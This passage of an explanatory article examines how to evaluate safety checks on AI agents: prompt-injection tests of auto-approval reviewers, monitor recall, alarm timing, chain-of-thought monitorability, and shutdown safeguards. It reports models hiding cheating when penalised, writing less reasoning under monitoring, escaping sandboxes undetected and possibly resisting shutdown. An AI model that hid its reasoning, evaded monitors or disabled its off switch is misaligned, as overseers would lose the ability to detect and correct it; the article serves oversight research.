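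The same limitation affects the fall in the testers' catch rate after 50 or more requests, because the early and late figures come from different people. Fatigue could explain the fall, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Randomizing when each tester sees the dangerous command, and counting testers who left before that point, would separate the two explanations.

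A planted command may also be easier to recognise than a real mistake, because it is clearly dangerous and doesn't have to fit the task. The branch deletion was harder to recognise because it looked like a reasonable way to do what the user had asked. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

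Anthropic also studied real sessions, which avoids the artificial environment. A model graded sessions from May and June that the company's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the figures exclude sessions that weren't flagged.

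Both studies favour auto mode over habitual approval, but neither compares it with careful human review. Users can be more demanding when they judge a larger piece of work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

### Separating the check from the agent

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure prompt injection. Its testers ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen beforehand, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

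But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without auto mode. If three models each faced 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. With a check that blocked nothing, there would still be about a 14% chance of seeing no successful attacks. The test therefore shows that these models rarely followed these particular injections, but gives little evidence of what auto mode added.

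An attack has to get past both the agent and the check, so

success rate = share of attempts where the agent complies × share of those that the check misses

When an agent almost never proposes harmful actions, the test can't measure how often the check misses them. After Yang and colleagues added clear limits to their requests, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns, so the reviewers had none to catch. To test a check separately, the developer has to give it harmful actions directly, as Apollo did by inserting them into recorded sessions.

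Codex did worse in the same test, but its results are more informative about the safeguards. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. In Auto-review mode, 5.83% did, so the reviewer and the sandbox together stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison. The testers used their own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions.

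Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against auto mode. In late August, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an attack aimed at Opus 5 with auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. The two results are compatible, because a defence can resist every attack in a fixed collection and still fail against one designed for it.

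### How much a small sample can show

Anthropic's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. If the true rate were 10% or 25%, a sample of 52 could quite easily produce a number close to nine. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

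Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With p = 9/52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 7% to 28%.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the choice of interval formula hardly matters for 264 correct detections out of 300, where the Wilson interval for recall is 83.8% to 91.2%. The choice matters much more when a check misses nothing. After no misses in 52 cases, the textbook formula gives an interval of 0% to 0% for the miss rate, while the Wilson interval reaches almost 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason.

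Estimating a miss rate near 17% to within five percentage points takes about 220 harmful cases, and estimating it to within two points takes about 1,360. Real cases are slow to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous and someone has to notice and label it. Synthetic cases reduce the sampling error, but they may not resemble real ones.

Ji and colleagues give a 95% interval of about 74% to 87% for auto mode's miss rate on vague requests, far above the interval for Anthropic's 52 cases. Sampling error therefore can't explain the difference, which must come mostly from the kinds of cases and how the researchers labelled them.

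Repeated runs of the same scenario add less information than new scenarios. If one injection fails against a model, it will probably fail the next time too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions can make the standard error more than three times as large. The formula that reduced nine judges to about two independent votes also works here. With ten runs of each scenario and a correlation of ρ between runs, 720 attempts are worth 720 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones:

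| Correlation between runs | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

Even the highest of these limits applies only to scenarios like the ones in the test, and not to attacks of a new kind.

Repeated runs still help measure how consistent the check is. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A developer who had repaired the reviewer between the first two runs might have credited the repair for the drop from 13 misses to 10. Comparing two versions therefore requires several runs of each on the same cases.

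### Whether the alarm comes in time

Miss rates usually count any alarm on a harmful session as a success, even one raised after a harmful email has been sent. Apollo's first lesson from its trial concerns whether a check should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Stepping in early risks blocking harmless work, while waiting leaves fewer chances to stop the harm.

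Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measure timing with a harm window. It opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one of their examples, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first alarm between these points counts as timely. One at message 1 is too early, and one at message 71 is too late. For harmful sessions,

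recall = share flagged early + share flagged in the window + share flagged late

The benchmark, published in October 2026, has about 6,200 simulated sessions. Some involve prompt injection, and others involve decomposition attacks, where a user splits a harmful task into requests that look innocent separately. The table shows four monitors that used Google's Gemma 4 model, each allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless sessions:

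| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks flagged in the window | Injections flagged | Injections flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole session, for harmful intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The whole session, for harm in the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
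| Quotations that a first model picks from the session | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor with the highest recall on split tasks had the worst timing of the four. Almost all mistimed alarms came early. When the researchers inspected a sample of 21 early alarms, most sessions already contained something suspicious, often a preparatory step, and only one contained nothing harmful up to that point. Allowing alarms up to four messages before the window raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points.

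An early alarm on a session that would otherwise end in harm still prevents the harm, so the window is too strict for some uses. But early alarms are a problem when the agent would have refused. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful sessions, changed so that the agent declines at the first harmful step. Most of the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies, so they would often have interrupted an agent that was about to refuse.

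Each recall and timing figure uses its own best threshold, chosen on the same sessions that produced the score. When the threshold was fixed on separate sessions instead, the timely share for split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. This drop directly measures the bias that step 3 is meant to prevent.

The percentages also depend on inexact labels. Language models marked where the harm began in the split tasks, and in a check of 40 sessions, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools. The attacks were not designed to evade the monitors, so an adversary who knew how a monitor worked could evade it more often.

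For the file-sending agent, an alarm can prevent the leak only if it comes before the email leaves. The company should count a later alarm as a miss when it measures blocking, even if the alarm helps staff respond to the leak.

### What a test report should state

- **The product:** the versions of the agent and the check, their settings and the date. Apollo expects to repeat its tests when a new version of a monitor comes out or the models become riskier.
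- **The attacker:** what the attacker knew and could change, how many attempts were allowed and whether the attacker saw the verdicts.
- **The attacks:** how the testers made them, how much effort they spent adapting them to this check, and why the results should carry over to real use.
- **The labels:** who decided that a case was harmful, which limits the request stated, and whether the check received the facts it needed.
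- **The threshold:** its value and the data that the developer used to set it.
- **The errors:** misses and false alarms as counts with confidence intervals, including the number of different scenarios and the number of runs of each.
- **The check's own contribution:** the result with the check switched off, and its miss rate on harmful actions that reached it.
- **The reasons for blocks:** how many were real decisions, and how many came from refusals, timeouts or unreadable answers.
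- **The effect of repairs:** which cases the new version gained and lost, and how it did on attacks that the developer never saw.
- **The timing:** how many alarms came early, in time to prevent the harm, and too late.
- **The cost to users:** how much legitimate work the agent still completed, how often it asked for confirmation and how much delay the check added.
- **The testers:** who ran the test, who paid for it and who chose which results to publish.

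## What an alarm that stays silent can and cannot show

Most runs never set off an alarm, so anyone who relies on a check has to decide how much its silence is worth as evidence. Let b be the chance, before the check examines a run, that the run contains harm. Let r be the check's recall and q its false positive rate. If no alarm sounds, the chance of harm becomes

b(1 − r) / ( b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − q) )

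Suppose b, the chance of harm before the check runs, is 5%. Anthropic's published figures for auto mode are a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. At those rates, silence lowers the chance of harm to about 0.9%. If the agent can cut the check's recall to 20%, silence lowers it only to about 4%.

The 83% recall figure comes from real overeager actions by agents that were probably not trying to get past a reviewer. Recall could be much lower against a different agent. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that the 83% applies to a new agent and assumes a recall of 20% otherwise. The average recall is then 76.7%, and the chance of harm when the alarm stays silent is 1.2%. About a third of that remaining risk comes from the 10% chance that recall is low. The real share is probably larger, because an agent that evades the check is more likely to be doing harm.

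A long record without alarms has the same weakness. If n independent runs produce no alarm, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmful runs is roughly 3/(nr), where r is the monitor's recall. For ten million sessions with no alarms, the limit is about one in 2.8 million if recall is 83%, but about one in 33,000 if recall is 1%. OpenAI's internal monitor raised no highest-severity alert in tens of millions of coding sessions. This is strong evidence against scheming the monitor can detect, but almost none against kinds it always misses.

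### Training a model against its check

Recall can fall when a developer trains the model to avoid alarms. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that was highly rewarded. If an alarm reduces the reward, the model can learn either to stop the bad behaviour or to hide the signs that set off the alarm.

Suppose a coding model earns 1 for passing a test. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, while cheating always passes. The model can cheat openly, which always sets off the alarm, or covertly, which never does. Its average rewards are:

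| Strategy | No penalty for an alarm | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Open cheating | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Covert cheating | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model gains nothing by hiding its cheating unless it is penalized for setting off an alarm. Covert cheating then becomes its best option, however large the penalty. The developer would see the alarms stop whether the model had stopped cheating or started hiding it.

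In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model read the chain of thought of a model that was learning to program, because the model often wrote there that it was about to cheat. When they penalised such reasoning during training, the model learned to leave out its intention but often kept cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, later warned that this way of monitoring models may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

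Developers have since applied some of this pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that the language models grading each attempt could read the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's argument that this did little damage. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and that a standard score for how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant.

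Redwood Research mostly agrees, but describes a kind of damage that both measurements could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that grader scored 1.5% of attempts, so it would have marked down 15 attempts in a million. A leading developer's training run may be large enough for even this to teach the model to stop mentioning such a desire, without changing the rest of its reasoning.

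The review estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed this kind of evidence. If it did, the chain of thought would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. But the developer would lose earlier evidence that the model had a bad goal, and later models trained on the model's outputs might inherit the problem.

Anthropic has made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, and nobody noticed for a long time. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A developer who promises not to train on the reasoning therefore also needs an automatic test to check that the promise is being kept. OpenAI found its own error with such a test.

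Keeping a model's reasoning away from graders may not be enough to keep it revealing. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that reasoning can also become less revealing when the reward doesn't match what the developer wants. The paper lists other possible causes, including that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answer can change the reasoning too.

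Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a repair that doesn't use a monitor. They add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty after reading the reasoning

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer honestly or to cheat, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its choice. If someone who reads its reasoning can predict the choice with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits. If the reasoning conceals the choice, the reader gains no information about it and the full bit of uncertainty remains.

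The researchers tested this method on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. The method rewards reasoning that helps predict what the model does, so it offers little reward for revealing an aim that has not yet affected any output.

Developers can also reduce the pressure by fixing the training task, instead of penalising the model, when an alarm exposes a flaw in the task. They can reserve another check for the final assessment and never use it for training or for choosing between versions. A developer who trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest alarms may have picked the one whose misbehaviour is hardest to detect.

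### When models write down less of their reasoning

A check that reads the chain of thought can also lose recall even if no one trains the model against it. Such checks work partly because models have had to write out intermediate steps to do hard tasks. OpenAI said in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) that monitoring reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. This advantage shrinks if a model can work out a harmful plan without writing it down.

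Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. One of their tests at AISI measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

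Planning a data leak differs from solving a maths problem, so the 40 minutes doesn't measure how long a plan Astra could hide. But a developer can no longer assume that a moderately difficult plan will appear in the text.

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often a model would omit something without being asked. OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that they are being monitored.

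A third test used a monitor that was given only the agent's actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The other 55% failed or triggered an alarm, so the monitor's recall on these attempts was at most 55%. With a prior risk of 5%, the remaining risk after such a monitor stayed silent would be at least 2.3%.

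Undetected escapes made up 45% of the runs in which the model tried to escape, but only about 16% of all runs, because the model refused to try in the other 64%. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, so its silence is better evidence against a long, complicated attack than against a short one.

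OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. As proxies for monitorability, Wang and colleagues studied how well models reason without writing anything and how well they can control what they write. Models tend to reason better without writing if they predicted text better before further training or if they have certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

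draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, brings together evidence for the first of these links and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. This would help outsiders, because better text prediction is a normal aim of model development. Developers are unlikely to give it up to preserve a monitoring method.

The evidence on how well models can control their reasoning is less settled. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and got worse with more training after the initial stage. Wang and colleagues' later result suggests the opposite for some kinds of training. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depends on what the model has to control and how researchers measure monitorability. A developer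 should therefore measure the monitor's recall directly instead of inferring it from how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning.

In OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's reasoning also contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, according to the system card quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. The post argues that OpenAI has no promising backup and that within a year, reading the reasoning will very probably no longer be an adequate safeguard. That seems too confident given the evidence so far. When Astra's agents tried to alter their own run records or weaken internal monitoring, their reasoning still showed the attempts, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

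Visible reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications, such as Mythos 5's claims that its targets were simulated, could make monitoring harder. A critic that accepts such a justification may approve the action even though the model's written reasoning contains everything the critic needed to block it.

### When to measure the check again

A check can become less reliable even if its code and threshold stay the same. The company with the file-sending agent might replace the underlying model, add a file-sharing tool or start working with customers who write in another language. Each change makes the old error rates less relevant.

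It is hard to tell from the number of alarms whether recall has fallen. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a week, ten of them harmful. With a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, the company gets about 48 alarms. If recall drops to 20%, it still gets about 42, because about 40 of the alarms are false in both cases. The weekly count normally varies by about seven in either direction, so six fewer alarms would probably look like chance.

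The company can measure recall by running known harmful cases through the check, with all real effects disabled. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 83% to 60%, it needs about 57 cases before the change and 57 after. Detecting a drop to 73% takes about 265 before and 265 after. The cases should come from the new model where possible, since old recordings can't show whether it hides harmful behavior in a new way.

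| Change | What to measure again | When |
|---|---|---|
| New model behind the agent | Recall on harmful actions by the new model, false positives on its ordinary work, and any probe fitted to the old model's activations | Before the switch |
| New tools, users or tasks | False positives on the new traffic, and recall on harmful cases that use the new tools | Before launch, then again after a few weeks of use |
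| New instructions, context or model for the check | Both error rates on the same cases, with several runs of each | Before the switch |
| Training that may have rewarded silence | Recall with a check that the training never used | Before release |
| No known change | Recall on a few known cases, and a careful reading of randomly chosen silent runs | At fixed intervals |

Reading silent runs (the last row) can find harms that nobody thought to include among the known cases, but it takes many runs. If a person reads 300 and finds no harm, probably fewer than 1% of silent runs contain harm that this person could recognise.

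For monitors that read reasoning, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets and code for comparing models over time. Its measure is recall multiplied by one minus the false positive rate, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. Auto mode's figures would give about 0.83, or 0.20 if recall fell to 20%.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, each with its own indicator. If several indicators worsen together, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. This helps in choosing a fix, since a better monitor won't recover information that the model never wrote down.

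OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a combination of methods for its staff's agents: tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming. The audits matter because recorded incidents include only those that somebody found.

### Whether the response still works

A correct alarm doesn't help if the response to it fails. An agent with broad permissions might be able to stop the process that would shut it down, and tasks it has already scheduled may keep running after the agent stops. The company should periodically trigger the alarm and check that queued emails, subagents and scheduled jobs all stop. The control that stops them should run under an account that the agent can't use.

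A more capable system might resist on purpose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument, which Vincent Conitzer quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, has four steps:

1. The system pursues some goal, such as fetching coffee.
2. It can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off first.
3. It is intelligent enough to work this out.
4. It therefore has a reason to disable the off switch, even if it places no value on its own survival.

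The argument is weakest at the first step. Training also shapes what a current language model does, so it doesn't simply pursue whatever goal its prompt contains. A system might place more weight on obeying its operators than on finishing the task. But a system can avoid an ending that nobody trained it to avoid. Conitzer notes an experiment in which agents trained to be curious avoided dying in games, even when death only sent them back to the start, because the start was already too familiar.

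If the argument holds, a tripwire that shuts down a system for becoming too capable may go off too late, when the system can already prevent the shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, discusses giving the system the goal of being shut down. Conitzer develops the idea by placing a deliberately weak sandbox inside one that is as strong as possible. A system that gets out of the inner sandbox finds a button that shuts the system down. The system's second goal is to do useful work, which it pursues only if it can't reach the button.

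For example, the developer could set up a website that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it. A system that gained unrestricted access to the internet would use that access to switch itself off. The system would cooperate with this tripwire, unlike an ordinary one, so the developer wouldn't need to detect a danger that the system was trying to hide.

Conitzer shows that a dangerous system would never come into existence if four premises were true:

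| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Every dangerous set of abilities is preceded by a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. | Developers would have to anticipate every danger. A system might manipulate people through its text interface before it could solve any of the puzzles that open the sandbox. |
| Developers build and fully test a system at that weaker level before trying a stronger one. | Abilities may jump, so that the first system able to escape is already dangerous. |
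| That system leaves at once and presses the button. | Training may give it a different goal from the intended one, or it may delay so that it can finish its other work first. |
| Developers then stop building stronger systems. | They may strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, especially if competitors are doing so. |

The proof is that developers would have tested a weaker system before building a dangerous one. The weaker system would have escaped and switched itself off, and the developers would have stopped there, so the dangerous system would not exist. Conitzer presents the premises mainly to show how hard they are to satisfy.

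The meaning of silence depends on the third premise. If the system always presses the button when it can, an untouched button shows that it can't yet escape. But a system that has learned some other goal might leave the button untouched even if it could escape.

The goal could also cause harm. A system might acquire resources to ensure it stays off, choose a destructive way to end itself, or frighten its operators if that is the quickest way to get them to switch it off. Conitzer would ask for a quick shutdown with little effect on the world, but specifying "little effect" is also an unsolved problem. People might also come to depend on a system for years before it finds a way to shut down.

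Conitzer considers the proposal a possible addition to other safeguards. For today's agents, a stop control outside the agent's reach is easier to build and test, and it doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

### When people rely on the check too much

A clean review can encourage people to take more risks. If the check's recall is r, the harm that gets through is proportional to

amount of risky work × (1 − r)

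If a check has a recall of 83%, a user who previously had no check could give the agent almost six times as much risky work before the total harm returned to its old level. If recall is only 20%, a 25% increase in risky work is enough. A user who sees only that the alarm is silent cannot tell which recall the check has.

Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex's Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also report that sessions using Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than those using manual approval. That is the product's purpose, but a user therefore sees far fewer of the agent's riskier actions and is less likely to spot a mistake that Auto-review missed.

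They reply that users weren't reading every command carefully before. Trębacz and colleagues describe some users who turned off the sandbox and all approvals, others who approved commands they didn't understand, and others who, like some Claude Code users, wrote overly broad permission rules. One configuration file they found always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. A reviewer with known weaknesses can prevent a lot of harm compared with these habits.

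Whether the reply holds depends on what the check replaces. If the old safeguard caught a share h of the harm, the new check leaves users better off on average as long as the amount of risky work grows by a factor of less than

(1 − h) / (1 − r)

For users who had no real safeguard, h is close to zero and the limit is the sixfold increase above. For someone who read every command and caught 95% of the harm, the limit is a factor of 0.29. If that person replaced reading with the check, they would have to give the agent less than a third as much risky work to keep harm from rising. They would do better to keep reading, with or without the check.

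The formula assumes that all harms are equally bad and that recall is constant. It therefore suits frequent, repairable mistakes, such as deleting a branch that has a backup. It is a poor guide when one miss could be disastrous or when an attacker can search for what the check misses. In those cases the developer needs limits that hold even when the check fails, such as removing the agent's access to the data.

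A lack of alarms is also a weak reason to remove those limits. If the company has blocked its agent from the payroll folder, the block may be why a year passed without an alarm about salaries. Removing the block would raise the chance of harm before each review, and the year without alarms would provide no evidence of how often the check catches a real salary leak.
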